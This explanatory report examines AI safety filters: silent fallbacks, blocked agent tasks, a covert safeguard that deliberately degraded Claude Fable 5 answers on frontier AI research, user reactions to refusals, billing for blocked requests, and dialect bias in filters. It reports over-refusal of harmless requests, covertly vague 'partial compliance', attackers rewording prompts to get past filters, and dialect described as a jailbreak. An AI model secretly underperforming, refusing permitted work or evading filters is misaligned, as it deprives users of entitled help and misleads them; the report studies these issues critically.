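Some blocks have no recommended fallback, including those from a Claude filter that targets attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, a form of distillation. Anthropic says this filter usually fires because the request asks the model to write out its thinking. That request can come from the deployer's own instructions. A maths-tutoring app that told Claude to fill in a "reasoning" section before each answer might cause its pupils' questions to be blocked, and the pupils could do nothing about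 it.

A deployer can also hide a fallback without meaning to. After one block, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, to avoid repeating an attempt that would probably fail. Those later replies include the name of the model that answered but not the marker for a switch. If the app shows a notice only when it finds that marker, the user will see one notice and then unlabelled answers from the weaker model. A single answer can also come from two models, because when a block interrupts an answer the user is already reading, the fallback model can continue from the text on the screen.

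### When one block stops a whole task

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps. At each step, it reads the task and everything done so far, calls a tool such as a file search, and uses the result to choose the next step. If a filter blocks a reply, the agent has no next step to follow, so the work stops unless the deployer has planned for blocked replies.

A blocked task can appear to have finished normally. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a block ends the model's turn and leaves the session idle. Anthropic notes that one of the status fields can then read "end_turn", as it would if the model had finished, so software that checked only this field would report the task as done.

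Resending the request often fails because the text that triggered the filter is still in the history, which the model rereads at every step. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue until the deployer removes or rewords that text. Clearing the whole history lets the agent continue but discards its work. The triggering text may be a sentence on a web page that the agent opened an hour earlier. Bedrock avoids this problem in one of its main interfaces, where the guardrail doesn't check tool results, but it therefore can't catch harmful material in them.

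A fallback applies only to the requests for which the deployer configured it. Some agents divide a large task among helpers, and the fallback setting doesn't carry over to requests that a helper makes from inside a tool. If a filter blocks one of those requests, the main agent could finish its report without that helper's section.

In a post titled *o3-deep-research* on Microsoft's community forum, a developer describes asking a research model to study a company's internal data. The model connected to the data and worked for some time, but a block late in the long task ended it with the status "incomplete" and the content filter as the reason.

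Blocked requests can also go unnoticed in large batches. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 patient notes to Claude overnight for summarising, and a filter blocks 100 of them. Anthropic marks blocked items in a batch as "succeeded", so the morning report would show 10,000 successes and no errors. Automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers isn't available for batches, so the hospital would have to find the 100 notes and resend them. Anthropic recommends that deployers count refusals and fallback answers separately and set an alert for any gap between the two.

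### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In all these cases, the provider at least tells the deployer that a filter fired. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with one safeguard that gave no notice to the deployer or the user when it fired. The safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced AI models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers worse.

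Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page safety report. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, which gives as examples building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. It lists three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- using "steering vectors", which alter the model's internal signals as it writes
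- retraining a small part of the model

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

That is a tiny share of all requests, but it could be a large share of the affected organisations' requests. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would have been impaired. They probably sent much more than average, but even at ten times the average, the share would be about 3%.

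Anthropic restricted Fable 5 because it worried that the model would help other companies build dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and because its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Critics objected to the secrecy and doubted the motive. In Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research while sabotaging others'. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, pointed to people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

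Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, argued more narrowly in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic's hidden safeguard misled people about what they were getting. He accepted that the company was entitled to run its visible biology and cybersecurity filters, however frustrating they were, and asked why it hadn't used an openly announced filter for AI research as well.

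Within about two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason given to deployers. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation for making the safeguard invisible at first. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the company must make it robust, which takes time. An invisible one gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests, release it sooner and expect very few false positives.

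The argument is plausible. A filter that attackers can test may need a wider safety margin, which would block more legitimate requests. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters.

However, a hidden safeguard harms the people it wrongly affects more than a visible block would. Suppose a university researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for a new way of training models, and the safeguard quietly weakens the code. The experiment fails, and the researcher concludes that the idea was bad. With a visible block, the researcher could have used another model or complained. Once the policy became public, anyone in the field who got a poor answer also had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had caused it, including the great majority whose requests were unaffected.

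Later evidence also weakens the case for secrecy. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the three areas where its filters had the lowest false-positive rates, but didn't give the rates. The visible filter now covers what Anthropic describes as a narrow set of tasks. This suggests that Anthropic didn't need to hide the safeguard permanently to keep it accurate. It doesn't prove that a narrow visible filter was possible at launch, because the company had three months to improve it.

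### How people react to different replies

People dislike flat refusals, and experiments suggest that some partial help softens the reaction more than an explanation does. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight exchanges each with a chatbot, for 3,840 ratings in total. Each exchange came with an imagined motive, either harmless or malicious. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone looking for jokes to turn into insults. The researchers had prepared five kinds of reply:

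| Reply | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declined without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declined and gave a reason |
| Redirection | Declined but offered related information |
| Partial compliance | Gave general information and never mentioned declining |
| Full compliance | Answered the question completely |

Participants liked full compliance best and direct refusal least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirection came in between. The imagined motive made very little difference to ratings overall.

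This result complicates the case against hidden safeguards. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. Users get no notice that anything is missing, which was also the main complaint about Fable 5. Participants were role-playing and rated each reply immediately, so they never had to rely on the vague answers. Someone who needed the missing details might have felt differently later.

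Redirection, the closest honest alternative in the experiment, scored lower. But it also offered different information, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from admitting the refusal.

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie, suggest that being open about a concern need not put people off if they still get help. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a language model to classify the answers in 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and refusals because the model lacked an ability or information won 16%. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38%, about the same as ordinary answers.

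Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, tied 41% and lost 51%. The data came from real requests, not a controlled experiment, so the people who received refusals had asked different questions from those who received ordinary answers. Some of the refusals were surely correct. Pasch found that users judged ethical refusals less harshly when the request was clearly sensitive, and preferred refusals that were longer and addressed what they had asked.

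Explaining refusals seems to improve user satisfaction only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions and answers, including either two or four refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. If this also holds for filters, a better message would help someone who is rarely blocked more than a biologist who is blocked every day.

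The reasons in that experiment were that the AI had found too little or conflicting information. A safety message might do worse, because it can imply that the user did something wrong. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A deployer that judged its chatbot only by satisfaction scores could therefore reward confident mistakes.

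Ratings also don't show whether people leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this with records of real conversations. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare what users did next in each case. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise results, and had no clear effect in the other six. Comparisons that don't adjust for what people asked can greatly exaggerate the effect. For the model Koala-13B, this adjustment shrank the gap from 21 points to 3.

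A user staying in the conversation after a refusal isn't always a good sign, either. In one GPT-3.5 dataset, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, also treats a refusal as part of a longer exchange and counts changing the subject as a refusal.

All these studies looked at refusals written by the chatbot itself. An error code or a blank screen may provoke a different reaction, and Kireyev's method would be hard to apply to a filter that always classifies the same text the same way. Users who dislike strict models can also switch to others. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimated that refusals by the major companies' models help weaker, openly available ones compete for risky requests.

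## Who pays for a blocked request in money and time?

When a request is blocked, the deployer usually pays the provider's charge, which is often under a dollar and sometimes nothing. The larger burden is probably the time users spend rewording questions and deployers' staff spend on workarounds, but nobody seems to have added it up.

### Anthropic's charges

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, everything it reads. Anthropic's charge for a blocked request depends on when the filter blocks it and, in some cases, on the subject.

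Under Anthropic's rules as of autumn 2026, a request blocked before any output is free if the block's category is cybersecurity or general harms, or if no category is given. The customer pays for the input if the category is biology, frontier model development or attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. If the block comes after the model has started answering, the customer pays for the input and any output already sent, whatever the category.

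The rules mention Fable 5 and 5.1 but not Fable 5.2. They probably apply to 5.2 too, because Anthropic's product page describes the same kind of filters for it and directs customers to the same fallback system. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

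Suppose a developer sends Fable 5.2 a request with 100,000 tokens of code and documents, and a filter cuts off the answer after 2,000 tokens. The charge is:

100,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.80 + $0.08 = $0.88

The developer has paid 88 cents for text that Anthropic advises developers to discard. The same request could cost much less, depending on the subject, the timing and whether the input was cached. Caching stores text the model has already processed so that later requests can reuse it at a lower price, which is $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2.

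| What happens to the request | Charge |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity block before any output | $0 |
| Biology block before any output | $0.80 |
| Any block after 2,000 tokens of output | $0.88 |
| The same, with all the input already cached | $0.10 |

Most blocks may therefore carry no token charge. By the earlier estimate, about three in four blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity, and those are free if they happen before the answer starts. Anthropic hasn't published how many blocks happen partway through an answer.

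A fallback model can continue the partial answer if the text is already on the user's screen. If the app instead waits for the complete answer, Anthropic leaves out the partial text and the fallback model starts again, but the customer still pays for the omitted text.

Apps that automatically resend blocked requests can also multiply the charge. The same model usually blocks the request again, so five retries of the 88-cent request could bring the total to $5.28 without producing an answer. The maths-tutoring app described earlier, whose own instructions triggered the filter on private reasoning, would incur a charge for every blocked question. At 2,000 input tokens each, 1,000 blocked questions would cost $16.

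A blocked request uses up some of the customer's rate limit, which caps how much they can send in a given period, even if they aren't charged for it. If the request falls back to a second model, it also counts against that model's limit. A deployer that expects many blocks therefore needs spare room in both limits.

### Why Anthropic charges for some blocks

Anthropic used to charge nothing for requests blocked before any output. When Fable 5 launched in June, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that these blocks were free on all of the company's production models. Anthropic was still telling customers the same in late August, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It has charged for output sent before a block since at least 2025.

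Anthropic says the newer charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker may send thousands of versions of a request to find one that the filter misses. Without a charge for blocked requests, the failed attempts are free. At Fable 5.2's prices, 100,000 failed attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $800, which might deter an amateur but wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

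Anthropic charges for blocked requests only in the three categories where, by its own measurements, filters make the fewest mistakes. The timing supports the idea that low error rates are the reason, at least for biology. Biology blocks were still free in late August, after the update that made Anthropic's biology filter trigger much less often.

However, the company describes its measurements in two ways. Its developer documentation refers to "low volumes" of false positives, while Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* refers to the lowest false-positive rates. If few people work in a filter's subject, the filter could produce a low volume of false positives and still block a large share of their legitimate requests.

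The charge also depends on Anthropic's narrow definition of a mistake, which excludes dual-use requests that the filter blocks as intended. A vaccine researcher can therefore still be charged for blocked requests even if the false-positive rate is low. Anthropic does advise such customers in advance against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic could refund the charge when a verified researcher's blocked request turns out to be legitimate. This would protect these customers while still making attackers pay, but Anthropic would have to review the blocks, which would also cost money.

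### A credit for retrying on another model

Anthropic offers a credit towards the cost of retrying a blocked request on another model. The credit covers an extra cost that arises because each model has its own cache, but it doesn't refund the blocked request.

Suppose an agent has a history of 100,000 tokens cached for Fable when a filter fires. The fallback model must cache that history again. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading it from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price. The credit would therefore cut the cost of the retry from the price of 125,000 ordinary input tokens on the fallback model to the price of 10,000.

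The developer in the 88-cent example would get no credit, because nothing was cached. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* confirms that a blocked request to Claude on Amazon's service earns a credit only if it had read from a cache.

Anthropic applies the credit automatically for developers who use its standard fallback tools, but those who write their own retries can easily lose it. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, they have five minutes to use it, and the retry must match the blocked request exactly, including the instructions, the conversation and the list of tools. Someone who resends the request after deleting the passage that seems to have triggered the filter would lose the credit. Requests sent in large batches don't earn one, and neither do requests blocked on the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

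In one unusual case, the customer may pay for the same tool calls twice. If a filter blocks a request after Claude has used tools that run on Anthropic's servers, the credit applies only if the fallback model continues the partial answer. Some requests require a fixed answer format that prevents this, so the retry runs the tools again and Anthropic charges for them again.

### Other providers' charges

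Anthropic's billing rules also apply to customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. Microsoft has its own rules for the OpenAI models on Azure, and they have become less clear. In April 2026, Microsoft said in *Plan and manage costs for Microsoft Foundry* that customers would pay whenever its service had processed a request, even if the result was an error. One of its examples was the error Azure returns when a filter blocks a question. A 2024 answer on Microsoft's help forum, *Does Azure Open AI charge for ratelimit error*, had said much the same.

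By May, Microsoft had dropped the example. In the newer version, Microsoft says the charge depends on whether "billable processing" took place, not on the error code alone, but doesn't specify whether running a filter on a question counts. Customers should probably still expect to pay for blocked questions, but to be sure, they would have to compare their bills with their own records of blocks. Microsoft tells them to treat the invoice as authoritative.

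On OpenAI's own service, a refusal that the model writes costs the same as any other answer of that length, according to a reply in *Content filtered and charging*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The reply isn't an official rule, and it doesn't cover OpenAI's separate checks on biology and cybersecurity requests.

Deployers who use Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails pay for the filter as well as the model. Before switching it on, they should find out what Amazon charges for the filter's check and for model work discarded after a block. Deployers using Google's Gemini filters should check the same two prices.

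### Rewording and retrying

For most users, the token charge is small compared with the value of their time. If a developer costs an employer $60 an hour, the 88 cents in the example pays for 53 seconds of work. A wrongful block that takes ten minutes to work around costs about $10 in wages.

Some of the best-documented cases come from users of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. In April 2026, people who had switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reported blocked requests in a forum thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*. One was blocked while building a web calculator, and another when asking the model to change a setting from true to false. A third, who was working on a scheduling program for a factory assembly line, tried the prompt "hello!" and then switched to an OpenAI model.

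A Cursor employee replied that the filter belonged to Anthropic and that Cursor couldn't influence its decisions. They added that Opus 4.7 had stricter cybersecurity safeguards than the previous model, and that the filter checks the whole conversation and the code as well as the latest message. If so, the person who typed "hello!" couldn't have avoided the block by rewording that message.

Rewording worked for one user, who was building tools to audit AI analysis of security-camera footage. The filter repeatedly blocked the message "Go ahead", which approved a plan the model had proposed. The user went back over the project's goals, showed the model specific files again and wrote a paragraph explaining why the work mattered. The blocks stopped and the model's work improved, though the user soon had to do something similar for another task.

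That user thought the first block was reasonable because the project could have looked like an attempt to add bias to a system. Explaining a request more fully can therefore have some value in itself. Another user replied that their own prompts were so innocuous there was nothing to explain.

Users of services that sell a fixed allowance may also pay for the extra attempts. One participant in the thread suspected that people were exceeding their plans' credit limits because they had to keep rephrasing legitimate requests. The participant gave no figures, and the cost would depend on how Cursor charges for blocked attempts. Each attempt also takes time, especially for someone who types slowly. Forum posts overrepresent people with problems, so they can't show how much time the typical user loses.

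A user can spend hours preparing a long prompt before the filter checks it. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use Fable 5 on its launch day to rewrite salmon in another programming language. Salmon is a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data. Patro wrote a detailed brief with instructions for building and testing the new version. The filter flagged it immediately, and the app offered to send it to Opus 4.8 instead.

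Under its June rules, Anthropic did not charge for tokens when a block came this early. The brief may still have been useful, since earlier versions of Opus had handled similar rewrites for Patro's laboratory fairly smoothly, and the new version of salmon eventually appeared. But Patro lost the chance to use the better model on a program whose only apparent connection with danger was that it processed biological data.

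### A slower or weaker answer

Falling back to another model saves the user from rewording the request, but the answer may take longer and be worse. If the filter fires before any output, the user waits for the blocked attempt to finish before the fallback model starts. Anthropic acknowledges this delay but doesn't say how long it usually lasts.

When Fable 5 launched, falling back to Opus 4.8 caused only a small loss of quality on average. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Opus answered some of the questions in Fable's score as its fallback, so the gap between the models themselves may have been slightly larger.

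The gap may have widened since then. Most Claude apps still send cybersecurity requests blocked on Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8, and biology requests to Opus 5. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2's advantage over Opus 5.5 varies widely by task. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, while Opus 5.5 completed 21.3%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher on one measure of office work.

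These scores don't show what users lose, because the blocked requests are not a random sample of work. A student with a basic biology question might get an equally good answer from Opus, but a security engineer tracing a subtle flaw might get a wrong answer and spend a day following it up. To measure the loss, a provider could give both models the same wrongly blocked requests and ask specialists to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

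### Engineering and support

Deployers have to build the software that handles blocks. At Fable 5's launch, Bricken and colleagues explained that developers couldn't turn on fallback for a whole account and had to include it in every request. They also warned that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave it out. A user who pressed "retry" after a block might then get no fallback.

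Usage reports can be wrong if they record the model the app requested instead of the one that answered. Each agent working on a shared task also needs its own fallback setup.

Anthropic's simplest option now retries a blocked request and chooses the fallback model automatically, so developers don't have to update a list whenever the recommended models change. A small business could probably set this up quickly, but a company with a large, older product might need to check dozens of places in its code. None of the providers publishes an estimate of how many hours this takes.

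Deployers also have to investigate unexpected blocks. One deployer described such a case in *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, a post on Microsoft's help forum about a vaccine-information assistant for patients that used only government and public-health sources. The assistant could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but Azure blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" and returned an error. The deployer had to diagnose the fault and ask for help. The patient didn't get an answer to the kind of question the service exists to handle, and might have looked for one somewhere less reliable.

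A business can also lose a sale. Another post, *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, describes a system that prepares price quotes for industrial products. A customer asked for a standard detection tube, which measures low concentrations of gas to keep workers safe. The filter rated the request as medium severity in one category and blocked it. The post doesn't show whether the customer found the product another way.

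Providers bear some of the support costs too. Nell (2025), in *OpenAI access blocked*, asked Microsoft why it had blocked an Azure OpenAI account and how to prevent this in a live product. Microsoft's support staff checked for several other possible causes, and its product team unblocked the account and adjusted the content filtering. Microsoft doesn't publish how many such cases it handles or what they cost.

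### Customers who leave

Some customers switch to another company's model after blocks. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, so his account is weak evidence of how many leave. But it is consistent with what the Cursor user did, switching to an OpenAI model after "hello!" failed.

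Whether the deployer or the model provider loses the customer depends on whether the deployer's product lets users switch models. Cursor could keep its subscribers by advising them to choose an older Claude model or GPT-5, so the loss fell mainly on Anthropic. The vaccine assistant offered no such choice. If a patient stopped using it, the public-health service would lose a user, while Microsoft would lose only the few cents that the patient's questions brought in.

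No provider has published the number of customers it loses through wrongful blocks. A provider couldn't work this out from cancellations alone, because customers also leave over price, speed or a better rival. It could estimate the number better by comparing similar customers before and after it loosened a filter. Anthropic's August biology update would have been a good opportunity, since it helped people with everyday questions much more than it helped virologists.

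## Are dialect speakers and second-language writers blocked more often?

Some filters flag harmless requests far more often when people write them in dialect, while others flag dialect and standard English at similar rates. In the most direct test, one openly available filter flagged 16% of harmless requests in standard American English and 44% of the same requests in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 0.2% of both. There is less evidence on second-language writers, and nobody seems to have published a test of how often a deployed filter blocks requests in imperfect English. In languages other than English, the better-documented problem is that filters miss harmful content.

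Nearly all of this research concerns filters against hate speech, insults, violence and sexual content. None of it covers Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity filters.

### How a filter learns to react to dialect

A filter learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the filter until its scores match the labels, using any features of the text that help, including spelling, grammar and vocabulary as well as meaning. If a spelling such as "sittin'" appears more often in the harmful examples than in the harmless ones, the filter will tend to score any text that contains it as more harmful.

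If a dialect spelling appears in 2% of harmful examples and 0.5% of harmless ones, a simple filter that treats each feature as separate evidence would multiply the odds that a text is harmful by 2 / 0.5 = 4. The spelling would raise a request that otherwise scored 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) to 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1), and a filter with a threshold just below 0.5 would block it. A request that otherwise scored 0.01 would rise only to about 0.04 and still get through. Dialect speakers would therefore be blocked more often mainly on requests that were already near the threshold, such as a question about a drug dose or a story with a fight in it.

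The bias can start with the people who label a filter's training data. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that annotators of widely used hate-speech datasets had disproportionately labelled tweets with features of African American English as toxic. Filters trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained filters on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often for tweets in African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews both studies, along with a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

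These filters are much older than the guard models companies use now, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. But guard models also learn from labelled examples, so they could go wrong in the same way.

Many guard models are built on general language models that may have been trained on very little dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, who found that African American English made up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Automatic quality and toxicity checks remove much of it before training.

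Including a small number of dialect examples in a filter's training data can make a large difference. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) retrained a small text filter several times on harmful and harmless requests for images, keeping the total number of examples fixed and varying the share in dialect.

| Share of training examples in dialect | Average gap in false-positive rate between dialect and standard English |
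|---|---|
| None | 11.5 percentage points |
| 0.5% | 5.2 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points |

The training set had about 4,150 examples, so 1% was about 40. The results for the top two rows varied widely between training runs. A filter for real traffic would probably need many more examples, because real requests are more varied than the test requests were. The filter with no dialect examples still had an average accuracy of 95%, so a developer who checked only the average could easily have missed its 68% accuracy for the worst-served group.

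The threshold then determines which of the raised scores lead to blocks. Sabadin and colleagues ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences in eleven languages. The typical score ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of the French sentences and 58% of the Portuguese ones. These rates are high because the sentences were designed to resemble hate speech, but they show that a single threshold can affect groups of users very differently.

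### Tests of filters on five English dialects

Kim and colleagues also tested existing filters on dialect. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,400 harmless image requests, based on photo captions, in five dialects, then compared how often three text filters flagged each version. The filters were OpenAI's moderation tool and two open filters that developers can use with image models, NSFW-T and LatentGuard.

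| Harmless requests flagged | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The dialect that did worst varied by filter. Compared with standard English, Jamaican English was flagged about half as often by NSFW-T but more often by LatentGuard. A deployer therefore can't assume that a filter fair to one dialect is fair to another, or that every dialect speaker is at a disadvantage.

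One of the requests described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on it. NSFW-T gave the standard version a score of 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69, above its threshold of 0.5. The rewording multiplied the filter's estimated odds of harm by about 30, although both versions described the same picture.

A test by Kim and colleagues suggests that NSFW-T was reacting to features of particular dialects rather than to unusual text in general. They added random typing errors to the standard requests until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a text-similarity model. The errors changed NSFW-T's flag rate on harmless requests by less than half a percentage point.

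OpenAI's tool flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless requests in each variety. The differences could easily be due to chance. These results make a gap as large as NSFW-T's very unlikely for these requests, but the test could not reliably detect a doubling of such a low rate.

The tool also flagged only 30% of harmful requests in standard English, 27% in African American English and 25% in Jamaican English. A filter that rarely flags anything will rarely block a legitimate request. Some deployers set their own stricter threshold on the tool's scores instead of using its verdict. They might find a dialect gap that this test would have missed, because a score can rise without crossing the original threshold.

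The study's main weakness is that a language model wrote the dialect. Kim and colleagues had a different model translate the requests back and found that they kept their meaning, but no native speakers checked whether people write this way. A model may put more dialect features into a sentence than a person would, which could exaggerate the gaps. Image requests also differ from the questions people ask a chatbot.

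Some safeguards make the result worse without blocking the request. PromptGuard adds a learned safety prompt to a request before an image model draws it. Kim and colleagues found that PromptGuard sharply reduced the match between the picture and the request for 20% of harmless requests in standard English and for 40% to 50% in the five dialects. The measure is rough, since a change of style or layout can also lower the match. Still, a dialect speaker might receive a poor picture with no sign that a safeguard had caused it. Another safeguard, which steers the image model while it draws, affected less than 1% of harmless requests in standard English and in each of the five dialects.

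### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of commercial services, which dates from 2024. The researchers sent over five million queries to five developers' services, which score text for hate speech and similar content. The table gives false-positive rates on two of the four datasets. The last column is based on a sample of 928 false positives, which two of the researchers sorted by probable cause.

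| Service | Longer comments | Short posts | Errors the researchers attributed to dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 7% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company) | 3.3% | 42.3% | 5% |

These rates are far higher than users would see in ordinary conversation. Half of the text in each dataset was hateful, and much of the rest mentioned groups that hate speech often targets. This probably explains most of the difference between OpenAI's 41% here and the 0.2% that Kim and colleagues found with requests for pictures of skateboarders and bedrooms. OpenAI's tool has probably also changed since 2024.

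The dialect column shows that dialect caused some errors, but not how often dialect speakers would be blocked. Whether a service flagged dialect disproportionately depends on how much of the harmless text was in dialect. If dialect caused 7% of a service's errors but made up only 1% of the harmless text, the service flagged dialect about seven times as often as harmless text in general. If dialect made up 7% of the harmless text, the service flagged it no more often than the rest.

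Words that name a group caused more of the errors. Between 6% and 27% of the errors were neutral sentences that the service seemed to flag because they contained a word such as "gay" or "Muslim". These words are common in hateful training examples, so the services had probably learned to treat them as evidence of hate. Hartmann and colleagues included disability among the groups they studied.

Some groups use slurs aimed at them as words of pride or affection, which researchers call reclaiming. Reclaimed slurs accounted for up to 10% of the errors. In an earlier test described by Sabadin and colleagues, two commercial services and two research models labelled most harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs as hateful, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. This is probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs. A filter with this fault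 might allow a teenager's swear-filled message about a bad day, but block one asking how to come out as "queer" to a parent.

Companies sell these services mainly for moderating comments and posts. The services are separate products from the filters on Google's Gemini models, Microsoft's current content filters and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. The 2024 results are a reason to test those filters on dialect, but they don't show how the filters would perform.

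### Dialect and model refusals

A model can also learn to treat dialect differently in its own answers and refusals. Many developers train models with a reward model, which scores possible answers by how likely human annotators are to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in mainstream English and in versions that software had converted to African American English. On average, the reward models were four percentage points less accurate at picking the preferred answer on the African American English versions. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

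Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more refusals. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly gave a higher score to a refusal when the request was in mainstream English, but gave a higher score to an answer that gave out a PIN when the request was in African American English.

All 17 reward models also gave higher average scores to the mainstream versions of the answers. But when Mire and colleagues tested pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, only six models scored mainstream English clearly higher, while nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. Awkward software conversion in the first test may therefore explain part of the apparent bias. But the human-written texts weren't answers to a question, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

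Haq and Saldías tested whether a model responds differently to users who write in a dialect than to users who state their identity. They gave two small open models 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some versions, the user began by claiming to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish.

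Of the two models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused, while Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete the task 1,743 times. Only 38 of these responses were outright refusals. The researchers call the rest "soft refusals", which include replies asking the user to provide the full prompt.

| What the user wrote | Soft refusals by Gemma 3 | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, stating a Black identity | 630 | 28% |
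| African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, with no identity | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | 0.7% |

Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training, seems too strong. They base it on the dialect versions having far fewer refusals than the versions with a stated identity. But the two remaining introductions, White and Singaporean, account for about 850 soft refusals between them, so introducing oneself at all made Gemma much more likely to fail. The introduction may have made it less clear which sentence to complete. Compared with standard English and no introduction, which is a better baseline, African American English did slightly worse and Singlish did better. Each dialect also appeared in only one fixed instruction, so a different wording could have changed the result.

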